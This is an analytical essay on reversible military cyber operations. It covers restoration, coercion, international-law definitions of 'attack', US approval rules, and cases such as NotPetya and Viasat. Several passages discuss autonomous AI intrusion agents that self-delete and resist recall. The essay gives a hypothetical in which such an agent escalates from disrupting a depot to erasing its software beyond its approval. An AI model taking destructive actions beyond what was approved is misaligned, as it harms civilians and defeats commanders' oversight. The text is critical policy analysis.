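If the depot can process 600 orders an hour, receives 300 an hour, and is stopped from midnight until noon, it needs another 12 hours to clear the backlog. If it receives 500 an hour, it needs 60 hours, and if it receives 600, it never catches up. In all three cases, denial, measured as lost capacity, falls to zero at noon. A military order that promises restoration "by noon" should therefore specify whether the system or its customers must be back to normal by then.

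Replacing equipment is even slower because it depends on suppliers and transport. For instance, Viasat shipped new modems to many customers after the 2022 attack on its satellite network.

Restoring a system does not undo the harm people suffered while it was disrupted. Rowe gives the example of a hospital patient on a computer-controlled respirator, who can die if the computer delays its actions. He also notes that the Georgian websites attacked during the Russian invasion of August 2008 were fairly easy to repair once the attacks stopped, but the government had been unable to tell citizens what to do during the outage, and some of the opportunities lost in that time could not be recovered.

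Easttom recommends that reviewers plan the rollback of an operation and verify restoration, alongside the legal analysis. This seems a sensible minimum, because a commander cannot know in advance that an untested backup or key will work.

### Attacks designed to be undone

Rowe, who works at the US Naval Postgraduate School, wanted attackers to build the undoing into the attack. He thought that they should be able to repair the damage faster and better than the victim could from backups. He proposed four broad approaches:

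- Lock the victim's data or programs with a key that the attacker keeps, and unlock them when hostilities end.
- Scramble them according to a recorded plan, then follow the plan backwards.
- Hold back information on its way to or from the victim, store it, and deliver it later.
- Deceive the victim into thinking that a working system has failed, and eventually reveal the truth.

Rowe acknowledges that each kind of reversible attack has a weakness. A victim with good backups can recover locked data without the attacker's help. Scrambled data is harder to repair from backups, and a partial repair can be worse than none because it may destroy pieces the attacker needs to reverse the scrambling. Withheld information is usually better late than never, but it cannot undo a physical attack that it would have helped to prevent. Deception damages no data, but it can make people distrust their computers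 for a long time, as Stuxnet did with Iran's engineers.

Rowe argues for outlawing irreversible cyberattacks, first because cyber weapons are unreliable. They exploit flaws that software makers keep fixing, so attackers tend to make them stronger than necessary to be sure of success, which raises the risk to civilians. An attacker can partly undo a reversible attack that turns out too strong. Campaigners have also used the lasting harm from land mines to argue for banning them, and Rowe suggests that treaties could ban irreversible cyberattacks on similar grounds.

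The analogy with mines is only partly convincing. Mines keep injuring new people after a war, whereas erasing a supply database does most of its harm once. Bomb damage is irreversible too, and states have not banned bombs for that reason. Rowe's argument is stronger as a comparison between erasing a database and locking it. If locking it would achieve the same military result, erasing it causes extra loss for no purpose. Whether the law already requires attackers to choose the less harmful option is a separate question.

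Rowe suggests that states might comply because they would want repairs to be cheap if they expected to pay reparations, and because using reversible attacks might lead their enemies to do the same. A neutral body such as the United Nations could hold the keys, so enemies would not need to trust each other with them. It could repair both sides' systems in alternating stages so that neither gained much advantage. Rowe also wants attackers to sign their attacks so that victims know who can undo them, which would be a lot to ask of forces that value secrecy. He concedes that making attacks cheaper to undo might encourage more of them, but thinks the risk of outrage, sanctions and counterattack would still deter states.

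### Relief as a reward

Reversibility may also make an attack more useful to the attacker. Smeets (2018), in *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations*, considers attacking an adversary's vital assets, such as electricity or telecommunications, to change its behaviour. Many of these assets are civilian, so attacking them raises separate legal problems. He argues that for such an attack to work as coercion, the attacker should control how long the effect lasts, meaning that the attacker can stop or reverse it at any time and the victim cannot.

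A reversible cyber attack would work somewhat like economic sanctions, in that the attacker keeps up the pressure until the adversary gives way and then stops. Smeets suggests, for example, that an attacker could copy data before erasing it and return the copy after the conflict. If the attacker has destroyed the data outright, the adversary has less reason to comply, because complying will not bring the data back.

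Smeets sees one advantage of covert cyber attacks over sanctions. Sanctions are public, so a leader who yields to them loses face, whereas a leader could yield to a covert attack without the public knowing. The adversary's government must still know who attacked it and be able to tell the attack from everyday intrusions, which is hard when attacks are frequent. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in February 2017 that the country had experienced 188 high-level attacks in three months.

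The bigger difficulty, which Smeets himself raises, is that an effect has to hurt the target enough to be worth ending. Physical effects, such as a wrecked power plant, hurt a great deal but are hard to reverse, while effects that stay inside computers are easier to reverse but may not hurt enough. This narrows the choice of targets, though the dilemma is probably less strict than it sounds, since a locked ordering system stays inside computers and could still leave an army without ammunition.

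Smeets also deliberately leaves the defender's characteristics out of his analysis. That simplification is reasonable in an article about strategy, but his definition of control depends on those characteristics. If a well-prepared depot restores its own records overnight, the attacker can no longer bargain over restoring them.

### Is a reversible effect a limited effect?

It is tempting to infer that a reversible effect is a limited one, which a commander can approve more readily or leave to an agent. The inference rests on four premises:

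1. The means of restoration works.
2. The attacker still has access to the target when it is time to restore it.
3. The harm in the interval is small.
4. The victim can trust the offer of restoration.

NotPetya is a good reason to doubt that the means of restoration will work. The malware spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays for a key. It demanded $300 in bitcoin. Security researchers soon found that the identification code shown on machines with locked disks was random, so the attackers could not have used it to work out a victim's key. The email provider also closed the only contact address on the first day. Easttom cites the attack for its economic harm to companies worldwide. The British and American governments blamed the Russian military.

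Victims with backups could restore their disks and the attackers could not, although victims had believed the opposite. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, according to its chairman.

NotPetya's makers probably never meant to restore anything, so the case is evidence of deceit and is weak evidence about honest attempts at reversal. A state that wanted to restore a system would test its method first, but a test on its own machines can't fully show how the method will work on the target. USSTRATCOM warned that cyber weapons depend heavily on conditions at the target, and the same is true of whatever reverses them. By the time the reversal runs, the attack has altered the machine, and worried staff may have tried to repair it. Rowe mentions victims who load the wrong backups and end up with incompatible software. Reversibility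 is believable for a simple lock that the staff leave alone, but much less so for a complicated set of changes.

The attacker may also have lost access by then. Easttom calls access perishable, because owners fix flaws, change credentials and rearrange their systems. According to the 2025 Verizon figures he cites, owners fully fixed only about 54 percent of the known flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, and took a median of 32 days. An intruder's way in might therefore last for weeks if nobody is looking for it. After a visible attack, people will look for it and may disconnect the system early on.

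Restoration need not depend on access. A flood of junk traffic ends when the attacker stops sending it. An attacker who has locked some records can send the key by any channel that reaches the victim, or can set the effect to expire at noon. However, an effect with a fixed expiry is hard to extend if the convoy is late.

Harm in the interval is the hardest premise to defend in general, because it depends on the target and the duration. If a depot handles 300 orders an hour and takes a week to replace a destroyed server, it fails to process 50,400 orders on time. If an attacker instead locks the system for 180 days and then returns it in perfect condition, the figure is nearly 1.3 million. The second attack is far worse for anyone waiting for supplies, even though it does no permanent damage to the system.

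A commander can limit the harm of a reversible attack by choosing a function whose loss people can tolerate and by setting a time limit. Rowe suggests that an attacker who is withholding information might block the locations of its own units but let reports of casualties through to the Red Cross. It is also fair to compare a reversible attack with the bomb it replaces, which would interrupt the same service and leave a ruin as well. These are good points in defense of the premise, but the limits come from the choice of target and duration rather than from reversibility. They are also harder to keep when the attack is meant to coerce. The pressure that Smeets wants to relieve as a reward is the harm done before the effect is reversed, so an attacker who keeps that harm small has little to offer.

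Trust is difficult because a locked system and a ruined one can look identical to their users. In *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?*, Fischerkeller (2022) calls the American claim about lower risk "a dangerous presumption" because it ignores context, such as a crisis in which both sides think war is likely and feel short of time. Leaders in such a crisis are more likely to treat an accident as deliberate. He adds that nobody has experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers.

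Fischerkeller's evidence comes partly from war games at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, each with 150 to 200 officials and experts. In five of the six, the players launched cyberattacks only after they had used conventional weapons, often saying that they feared escalation. He also cites an experiment about an attack on a US power plant, in which members of the public were far more reluctant to escalate by cyber means than by conventional or nuclear ones. He takes this as more evidence that people see cyber operations as different, but it might equally suggest that cyber operations provoke milder responses. Neither study, as he describes it, isolates reversible attacks. His criticism is also a little hard on the drafters, who wrote only that reversible effects "may" carry less risk. Still, he is right that a victim cannot be expected to react to an attack's reversibility if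 it cannot see that the attack is reversible.

An attacker could make the offer more credible by restoring something small first, as ransomware gangs do when they unlock a sample file. It could also leave the key with a neutral party, as Rowe proposes. Either step would take time, which is scarce in a crisis, and the victim would need to know who the attacker was.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow, because none of them concerns scope. An attacker with working keys could lock the records of every supply depot in a country and unlock them within the hour. The effect would be reversible but not limited in scope. An order has to limit scope, level and duration separately.

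### Agents that erase themselves

In the leaked ECHOTRIBBLE papers, the Army wants agents that seldom report and then destroy themselves. This can conflict with disabling a target "temporarily", which the Army also allows for.

Suppose an agent encrypts a depot's records at midnight, then deletes itself and the only key at 00:30. Until 00:30, the operator can reverse the effect. After that, the operator can no longer do so, although the depot's staff would see no change. If the staff have no backups, the agent has destroyed the records when its order was only to disrupt the service.

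Developers can write the reversal for a fixed program in advance because they know what the program will change. An agent's running record of its actions may be the only account of what it altered. If deleting the agent also deleted that record, along with any key it held, Army engineers would be unable to undo the changes even if they could still get into the network.

USSTRATCOM passed on a working list of features a cyber weapon system should have where applicable, including positive control by the operator and a mission log like an aircraft's black box. An agent that rarely communicates and then erases itself would struggle to provide either. It could transmit the log before erasing itself, but it would have to disguise that transmission too.

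Silence also makes an attack harder to stop early. Rowe thinks that if Georgia had surrendered midway through the 2008 attacks, the attacks would probably have continued for quite a while, because the attackers had coordinated them mainly during planning. Similarly, if the two sides agreed to a ceasefire at 03:00, an agent that was not listening for new orders would keep the depot closed until noon.

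Self-deletion doesn't make an effect less reversible when the effect expires by itself or the commander is content to let the victim do the repairs. Otherwise, someone has to arrange the restoration before launch. Headquarters could create the key and keep a copy, but the key would undo only the lock, not the other changes the agent made on the way in. The order could instead require the agent to restore the service and check that it works before deleting itself. The agent would then have to survive until noon, and the plan would fail if the depot's staff found and removed it at ten.

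A third possibility is to leave the means of restoration in the depot's network. USSTRATCOM's list of weapon risks suggests that whoever finds it might trace it to its source or reuse it. If the depot's staff find it, they can restore their system, and the commander loses the reward that Smeets had in mind.

The obvious rule would bar an agent from deleting itself while an effect that only it can reverse is still in place. The rule would apply even when the depot's staff were about to catch the agent, so the commander would have to decide before launch whether losing the agent to the enemy would be worse than leaving the damage permanent.

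## What law and approval rules make of these categories

Suppose the depot's ordering system runs on servers that the army rents from a civilian hosting company, and a commander orders a cyber unit to disrupt it from midnight to 06:00. Under US doctrine, the order is nearly complete because it gives a level and a duration and calls for a cyberspace attack. But the order alone isn't enough to determine whether the operation is an "attack" in the legal sense or who has to approve it. Those answers depend on how the unit stops the system, who else uses the servers, whether the two countries are at war, and which country's lawyers review the order.

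### "Attack" in law and in doctrine

Schmitt (2012), in *"Attack" as a Term of Art in International Law*, distinguishes two legal meanings of "attack". An "armed attack" gives a state the right to use force in self-defence. In the law of armed conflict, which governs the fighting once a war has begun, an attack is a kind of military operation subject to special restrictions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". An act can count as violent because of its results, so a cyber operation that opens a dam above a town would qualify.

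This classification matters because several of the main rules that protect civilians apply in full only to attacks. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, group them under three principles:

- Distinction: attackers must aim only at military objectives.
- Proportionality: they must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
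- Precaution: they must do what is feasible to check the target and to limit civilian harm.

US officers use "attack" much more broadly than the law does. Bobenrieth and Watts (2025), in *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment*, note that jamming, altering content, slowing a system and blocking access to it are all forms of attack under recent Army doctrine. They warn that a lawyer who applies the legal rules on attacks to operations below the legal threshold for an attack "risks profound legal error".

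The legal definition also depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect, not on actual effects. An operator who unforeseeably crashes a fragile server while copying files may therefore have carried out a cyberspace attack but not an attack in the legal sense. A unit that cuts an airfield's electricity to crash an aircraft has carried out an attack in the legal sense, even if the emergency generators start in time and the operation denies the adversary almost nothing.

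### When loss of function counts as damage

Lawyers widely agree that a cyber operation is an attack if its planners can reasonably expect it to kill, injure or cause physical damage. They disagree about operations that only stop something from working, which are far more common.

The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study by experts whom NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia convened, reports that they disagreed about whether loss of function counts as damage. Some thought it never does. Most thought it does if the owner has to replace physical components to restore function. Some of that majority also included cases where the owner has to reinstall the operating system or essential data. A few thought it did not matter how an object was disabled, because an object that nobody can use is damaged.

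The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a position close to the last group's. It regards an operation designed to disable a computer or network as an attack, whether the attacker uses explosives or software.

States also disagree about what counts as an attack, as their statements in *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, from CCDCOE, the centre behind the Tallinn Manual, show. Israel requires death, injury or physical damage, so mere loss of function is not enough. Denmark also looks for physical damage but includes foreseeable secondary effects, such as deaths that follow when a military air traffic control system fails. Costa Rica counts any disabling of a computer, "temporary or permanent, reversible or not", and gives ransomware as an example. France takes a middle position, counting a temporary or reversible loss of service as an attack if the adversary has to act to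 restore the system, for instance by repairing equipment or reinstalling a network.

Israel's main argument is that armies have never treated electronic warfare or economic sanctions as attacks, and it sees no new rule for computers. Ireland replies that on this view an operation to shut down a civilian electricity or banking network might escape the rules that protect civilians, which would defeat the purpose of the Geneva Conventions. Israel seems to be more accurate about past practice, though Ireland seems to explain better what is at stake. Anyone who sides with Ireland still has to explain why stopping a computer differs from jamming a radio. One possible answer, based on the French test, is that a jammed radio works again as soon as the jamming stops, while a wiped computer does not.

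Biggio and Kastelic count 24 states that mention "attack" in their published positions. Twelve take an expansive view that does not require physical damage, six take a restrictive view, and six have not taken a side. Colombia and Slovenia joined the expansive group with statements published in 2025. The count involves some judgment. New Zealand refers to "physical damage, including loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic take this to mean permanent loss and class it as restrictive, whereas CCDCOE lists New Zealand among the states that do not require physical damage.

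The United States has given factors instead of a definition. The US Department of Defense's *Cyber Operations* (2015), a chapter of its *Law of War Manual*, treats "only reversible effects or only temporary effects" as signs that an operation is not an attack. Its examples include defacing a government webpage, causing a minor, brief disruption of internet services, and briefly disabling communications. It does not define "brief" or "reversible", or say whether the attacker or the victim must be able to reverse the effect.

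The chapter is also old. The Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, complained in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the department had not updated even the chapter's citations when it revised the manual that July. The chapter remains the main American guidance, although the department's senior lawyers have since added to it in speeches.

The table shows how these views apply to three ways of stopping the ordering system for six hours during a war, assuming that nobody dies and no other equipment fails.

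| Is it an "attack"? | Junk traffic floods the system until 06:00, then it recovers by itself | Attacker erases software; staff reinstall it by 06:00 | Attacker damages a component; staff replace it by 06:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US doctrine | Yes (disruption) | Yes (disruption) | Yes (disruption) |
| Israel and Denmark | No | No | Yes, unless the damage is trivial |
| Majority of Tallinn experts | No | Disputed among them | Yes |
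| France | No | Yes | Yes |
| Red Cross | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Costa Rica | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US *Law of War Manual* | Probably not, if six hours is "brief" | Unclear | Probably |

Whether an effect counts as an attack therefore depends on the method and the reviewing country, even when the level and duration are the same. France and Denmark are both NATO members, so an allied headquarters could receive two different legal opinions on one order.

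Locking the system is harder to classify. If the attacker unlocks it at 06:00, the depot's staff have nothing to restore, and the operation seems to fall below the French threshold for an attack. If an agent deletes the only key at 00:30, the staff have to rebuild the system, and France would call the operation an attack. The legal test depends on reasonable expectations, so a planner who knows in advance that the agent will erase itself can hardly count on the system being unlocked.

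An operation classed as "destroy" is not necessarily an attack in the legal sense either. If an attacker erases the depot's records and no copy exists, US and Danish officers would both call the records destroyed. But under Israel's and Denmark's legal positions, the erasure would not be an attack unless it foreseeably harmed people or physical objects.

### Below the threshold

In one respect, an operation below the legal threshold is less safe for civilians, because US lawyers allow it a wider choice of targets. The US Department of Defense says that such operations generally need not be directed at military objectives and may be directed at civilians or civilian property. They must still be militarily necessary, and must not inconvenience civilians unnecessarily.

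Biggio and Kastelic disagree, writing that even operations below the threshold of an attack must be directed at military objectives, with exceptions such as espionage and psychological operations. They are not entirely consistent, since they say in one worked example that the rules of distinction would not limit such an operation. They maintain throughout that commanders must take "constant care" to spare civilians. The limits on an agent with permission for "anything short of an attack" would therefore depend heavily on which lawyers had written the permission.

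Other rules apply whether or not the operation is an attack. Under the American manual, a unit may destroy or seize enemy property only if the necessities of war imperatively demand it. It is unclear when this rule covers data. Bobenrieth and Watts think US lawyers have overlooked it in cyber operations. The rules also limit manipulation. A unit may disguise its traffic as coming from enemy computers, but it may not forge a message in which the enemy's head of state announces a ceasefire. An order to "manipulate the enemy's messages" covers both the lawful act and the unlawful one.

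### Servers that civilians share

The army's use of the rented servers can make them a military objective if they contribute effectively to military action and stopping them offers a definite military advantage. A system that supplies troops in combat probably qualifies, but the hosting company may also have put a pharmacy's files on the same machines.

Whether those files have legal protection of their own depends on whether data is an "object". Biggio and Kastelic found that only 11 states had addressed this question. Seven regard at least some data as an object, two do not, and two want more study. If data is an object, the pharmacy's files remain a civilian object even though the server is a military one. The attacker must then aim at the army's data and count any loss of the pharmacy's files as civilian harm. If data is not an object, the attacker has to count only injuries and damage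 to equipment or other physical things.

Two data centres that share a power grid illustrate the difference. One runs military simulations, and the other stores civilian social security records. An attacker plans to use software that will delete data at both but cause no physical damage. This is not an attack on the restrictive view, but it is on the expansive view, and it would be an unlawful, indiscriminate one if the software spread through military and civilian data without distinguishing between them. The expansive view can also favour cyber operations. An attacker who could gain a similar advantage by hitting either the building or only the military data in it may have to choose the data, because that endangers civilians less.

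If a six-hour stoppage does count as an attack, American lawyers would leave some civilian harm out of the proportionality calculation. The department says that a minor, brief loss of internet service is generally excluded, as are the resulting business losses, such as missed online sales. But if a hospital uses the same servers and patients will foreseeably die without its records, the stoppage is an attack even under the Israeli and Danish tests, and those deaths count in the calculation.

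The location of the servers also matters. The department's lawyers think that a state at war may route its traffic, apparently even a cyber weapon, through public networks in a neutral country, as long as it has no destructive effects there. That permission doesn't extend to stopping a server inside the neutral country, and the effect word in the order doesn't show where the server is.

### Countermeasures and obligations that can resume

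In peacetime, a state might justify stopping the depot's system as a countermeasure, an act that would normally breach the state's international obligations but is lawful because it responds to another state's breach. An older US legal assessment, quoted in the Defense Department's manual, gives an example from aviation. After France suspended American commercial flights into Paris, the United States suspended French flights into Los Angeles, and in 1978 a tribunal ruled that the United States was entitled to do so.

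The UN's International Law Commission wrote down the general rules on countermeasures in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Article 49 requires states, "as far as possible", to take countermeasures in a way that lets them resume the obligations they have suspended. Suspending airline flights easily meets this requirement, since both governments can let the flights start again the next day.

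Strictly speaking, the rule concerns a state's obligations, not the condition of a computer. A state that erases the depot's records as a countermeasure can later resume respecting the other state's sovereignty, even though the records are gone. But the commission's commentary also addresses effects, warning that inflicting irreparable damage could amount to punishment, which is not a lawful purpose for a countermeasure. It also says that a state with several lawful and effective options should choose one that allows it to resume performing its obligations, while accepting that a state cannot always undo every effect. The rule therefore gives states a reason to lock records rather than erase them, but it does not ban all irreversible effects.

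Not every reversible effect is lawful. A countermeasure must aim to make the state that broke the law comply again, must be proportionate to the injury, and must not involve force. US lawyers think that crippling a military's logistics might be a use of force, although disrupting one depot for six hours probably would not be. A countermeasure must also end once the other state complies. An agent that cannot receive an order to stop is badly suited to carrying one out, even if its effect expires at 06:00, because that state may comply sooner.

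### Who may approve the operation

Approval rules sort operations differently again. In its 2009 lexicon, USSTRATCOM kept the question of what a cyber weapon is meant to do apart from the question of who may authorise its use. It answered the second with three example categories, based on risk:

- Category I: a combatant commander, who runs US operations in a region or function, may release the weapon.
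- Category II: the commander may use it in specific operation plans that already have approval.
- Category III: only the president or the secretary of defense may release it.

A weapon designed to disrupt could fall into any of these categories. Assigning a category also means assuming that what is released is a particular weapon with a known risk. An AI agent that can suspend a service, erase data or alter records poses several risks. Its operators would have to either give it the strictest category that any of those actions requires or set a release authority for each action.

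President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 20, a classified order of October 2012 that leaked the following year, required specific presidential approval for operations reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". It defined these as loss of life, significant retaliation against the United States, significant damage to property, serious harm to US foreign policy, or a serious economic impact on the United States.

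This test applied even to collecting information, so it did not depend on the line between exploitation and attack. It also covered the adversary's reaction, which the words "deny" and "disrupt" do not. Stopping one depot for six hours in the middle of a war might add little to the risk of retaliation, but an operation with the same target, level and duration could easily have needed the president's approval during a tense crisis.

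President Trump replaced the directive in 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which is classified. Paul Ney, then the Defense Department's general counsel, said in 2020 that it allowed the president to delegate well-defined authority to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive cyber operations. The Biden administration reviewed the memorandum in 2022, and press reports suggested that the Pentagon would keep most of its authority. The text of the current rules does not seem to be public.

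Bobenrieth and Watts conclude from public sources that offensive cyber operations need presidential approval unless the president has delegated specific operations to the secretary. They found no clear sign in Army doctrine that brigades, which have roughly 3,000 to 5,000 soldiers, could approve such operations. They expect this to change in a major war, because scattered headquarters with poor communications could not wait for Washington. Those headquarters might also have less legal advice. In a 2017 exercise, the only lawyer advising a corps operations centre for three weeks was less than a year out of law school.

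### Grading the harm to others

The Joint Chiefs have also graded collateral effects. Around 2010, General James Cartwright, then their vice chairman, circulated a list of terms because he found that "computer network attack" could mean anything from corrupting a database to destroying a power grid. In the attached lexicon, Cartwright, in *Joint Terminology for Cyberspace Operations*, gave four levels:

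| Level | Effect on people or property that are not lawful targets |
|---|---|
| High | Substantial, with a reasonable probability of death, serious injury, or serious harm to the affected nation's security, economy or public safety |
| Medium | Substantial |
| Low | Temporary, minimal or intermittent |
| No | None; only the adversary's people and systems suffer |

These levels describe what happens to everyone except the target, information that "disrupt" leaves out. They are still hard to apply to the rented servers. If the unit stops only the army's ordering system, the level should be "No". But the lexicon lists effects on dual-use computers as collateral, even though a dual-use server can be a lawful target, so a cautious reviewer might choose "Low".

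If the pharmacy's website also goes down for six hours, "Low" seems right. If a hospital loses its records for six hours, the effect is temporary, which fits "Low", but patients may die, which fits "High". Presumably the drafters meant the more serious level to apply. A human reviewer would assume so, but an agent's instructions should state this rule, because an agent that looked only at duration could choose the wrong level.

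The lexicon's legal test is also looser than the one in Additional Protocol I. The lexicon weighs collateral effects against the "overall military advantage" of an activity, whereas the Protocol requires weighing them against the concrete and direct advantage of an attack. A "Low" grade therefore helps an approving officer but does not settle whether the operation is proportionate.

### Does the autonomy directive apply?

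Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's best-known rule on machines that choose their own actions, does not fill these gaps because it exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. The exemption appears in the January 2023 edition and, in similar form, in the 2012 edition. For the weapon systems it covers, the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Certain autonomous weapons also need a review by senior officials before development and another before use. An AI intrusion agent like the one the Army wants from ECHOTRIBBLE would not need those reviews under the directive.

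The agent might still need a legal review as a weapon. Defense Department policy requires one when the department acquires weapons, including those that use cyber capabilities, although not every cyber capability counts as a weapon. Reviewers would probably ask whether the agent is inherently indiscriminate, like a destructive virus programmed to spread uncontrollably through civilian networks. Software that copies itself between devices, as ECHOTRIBBLE's slides describe, is not automatically unlawful, but its makers would have to show that they can confine it.

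In US practice, lawyers also review each operation, and an open-ended order gives them less to examine. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Tan, 2026) describes a similar problem with civilians who launch AI agents in wartime. Whether such a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting may depend on how much of the operation they fixed before launch, and none of the AI governance tools examined in the paper records this. The paper is about when civilians lose legal protection, but a military lawyer would need the same information to know what a commander had approved.

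Suppose the unit has approval to stop the depot's system by flooding it, on the basis that this is a brief disruption and not legally an attack. At 00:40 the depot's staff block the flood, and the agent considers erasing the system's software instead. Erasing it might still fulfil the order to "disrupt until 06:00", but the French would now call the operation an attack, American lawyers might too, and the pharmacy's files may be at risk. The agent's permissions therefore need separate fields for the legal classification, the release authority and the highest acceptable collateral level, tied to the particular action and target. Without these fields, the order to "disrupt" would not require the agent to stop and ask before erasing the software.

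## Why the same action can produce different effects

US doctrine classifies cyber operations by their results, but an agent can only choose actions, and the result depends partly on the condition of a network that somebody else owns and runs. For example, an agent that is about to erase a depot's ordering system may not know whether the depot has a backup, and so whether erasing the system will disrupt it or destroy it.

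### A bomb and a cyber weapon

USSTRATCOM's 2009 lexicon compares a cyber weapon with the Mk 84, a simple unguided bomb, to explain why a cyber weapon's effects can vary. A Mk 84 explodes with a known force in a desert, a forest or a city because it depends very little on its surroundings. A cyber weapon relies heavily on specific conditions, such as a particular operating system or a network of a certain capacity. If planners have misjudged the target, the weapon may do nothing, have the wrong effect or be discovered by the adversary.

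A bomb's explosion is predictable, but its effects depend partly on the target. Whether a building collapses depends on how it was built, and the number of deaths depends on how many people are inside. Planners can still expect a known blast to cause some damage, but they can't assume that a piece of software will have any effect on someone else's machine.

The lexicon defines four terms that help to separate what a weapon does from what follows:

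- The weapon action is whatever the weapon itself does when someone triggers it. A bomb produces blast, heat and fragments, while a cyber weapon might write to a computer's memory.
- The target state is the condition of the target with respect to a military objective.
- The probability of effect is the chance of a specific impact on a target's functions or behaviour, given a weapon action.
- A misfire is a weapon's failure, in whole or in part, to take its designed action.

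USSTRATCOM's examples of target states mostly describe how far an intruder has got, though its staff add that planners may also need to track the target's defences and whether its owners know about the intrusion. A description of the target's state should also include its backups, spare machines and connections to other systems, because these determine how long a loss lasts and who else it affects.

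The staff suggest thinking of an effect as the transition from one target state to another. On that view, one action can have several possible effects because it can start from several different states. In their example, an intruder gains deeper access to a machine. Normally nothing else happens, but if the administrator has quietly set up an alarm, the same action also alerts the defenders to the intruder.

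A weapon that erases exactly the files it was built to erase has not misfired, even if the depot had no backup, so that an intended disruption became destruction. A weapon could therefore get a perfect score on a test that counted misfires while repeatedly destroying targets it should have disrupted. USSTRATCOM's staff proposed the word "consequence" for such unintended outcomes, but only for discussion.

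For similar reasons, the staff did not want planners to choose a weapon by its advertised effect alone. They describe a "disrupt" weapon that floods a network with traffic. It ties up the network only if the network's capacity is below a certain limit. On a larger network, the same amount of traffic disrupts nothing, through no fault of the developer.

Repeating a failed cyber attack usually does not help either, because the software does the same thing each time to a target that has not changed. A second bomb may work where the first was faulty, but USSTRATCOM's staff thought that firing a failed cyber weapon a thousand more times would generally not improve the odds. A 90 percent success rate for a cyber weapon therefore mostly reflects the share of targets that are vulnerable to it.

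The staff also worried about operators who improvise when the target has changed and the approved weapon no longer works. In their example, the mission has approval for an effect but not for any particular means. The staff compared the operator to a soldier who goes in unarmed and may use whatever he finds, which might include an enemy's biological weapon. Commanders trust soldiers in that position partly because the consequences of fists and rifles are obvious, unlike those of an improvised cyber technique. The staff did not settle whether each such technique needs its own legal review. They were discussing an exceptional situation, but an AI agent improvises routinely.

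### Twenty orders to disrupt

One can write the relationship as a conditional probability:

P(effect | action, target state)

This means the probability of an effect, given both the action and the condition of the target. USSTRATCOM's definition mentions only the action. An agent that does not know the target state has to average over the possibilities, weighting each by how likely it is:

P(effect | action) = Σ P(effect | action, state) × P(state)

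Easttom's formula for the expected value of an operation uses a looser term, P(effect | access), the probability of the effect given access. The formula multiplies this by the probability of access and the value of the effect, then subtracts the risks of exposure, spillover and escalation. It has no separate term for doing more to the target than the order intended. A reviewer could add one, since Easttom offers the formula as an aid to debate and not as a prediction.

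Suppose that 90 percent of an army's depots keep a usable backup of their ordering systems. An order to disrupt one depot by erasing its system then carries a 10 percent chance of destroying it, which a commander might accept. But suppose an agent does the same thing at 20 depots, whose backup arrangements are independent of one another. The chance that all 20 have backups is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. The chance of destroying at least one system is therefore

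1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

even though every order said "disrupt". On average, the agent would destroy two systems, and it has roughly a one-in-three chance of destroying three or more.

Depots in the same army are probably not independent, since they may share a supplier or a backup policy. In the extreme case, either all 20 have backups or none does. The chance that the agent destroys at least one system then falls to 10 percent, but if that happens it destroys all 20, so the average is still two. A commander who approves the orders one at a time would not see the difference between this case and one where the depots are independent.

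Small risks matter more with agents than with human teams, because agents are easy to copy. If 200 agents each have a 1 percent chance of destroying a separate target, the chance that at least one target is destroyed is about 87 percent.

An agent could look for a backup first and erase the system only where it finds one. With a perfect check, it would destroy nothing, but it would leave about two of the 20 depots open and so fail to carry out those orders. With an imperfect check, some of the risk remains. Let b be the share of depots without a usable backup, m the share of those that the check wrongly passes, and n the number of depots. The chance of destroying at least one system is

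1 − (1 − bm)ⁿ

The table gives the results for 20 depots when b is 10 percent.

| Depots without a backup that the check wrongly passes | Average number of systems destroyed | Chance of destroying at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All (no check) | 2 | 88% |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 64% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 in 200 | 0.01 | 1% |
| None (perfect check) | 0 | 0% |

A check that catches nine out of ten dangerous cases still leaves nearly a one-in-five chance that something goes badly wrong. Reducing that chance to 1 percent requires a check that misses no more than one dangerous case in 200.

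With real checks, the agent would also make the opposite mistake and spare some of the depots best able to recover, because a careful depot keeps a copy offline, where an intruder cannot see it. The backups that the agent can see are on the network, where the erasure might reach them too, and the depot's staff may never have tested them.

### Viasat

The best-known wartime example is the attack on KA-SAT, a satellite network that provides broadband across Europe. Early on 24 February 2022, as Russian troops were invading Ukraine, attackers broke into the part of the network that manages customers' modems and sent commands to many of them at once. Viasat, the American company that owns the network, reported in its *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) that the commands overwrote data in the modems' memory and left them unable to connect, "but not permanently unusable". The attack affected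 several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. It did not harm the satellite, and the network was largely stable within hours.

The effect was reversible in principle, because a factory reset could fully restore the modems, but in practice this depended on the customer. Viasat fixed some modems promptly with over-the-air updates. Where that was not enough, new modems were the quickest way to restore service, and the company had shipped nearly 30,000 of them by 30 March.

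Some of the lost connections served wind turbines. Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022) reported that Enercon, a German manufacturer, had lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 turbines in central Europe with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept generating power in automatic mode, according to a company statement on the industry site evwind.

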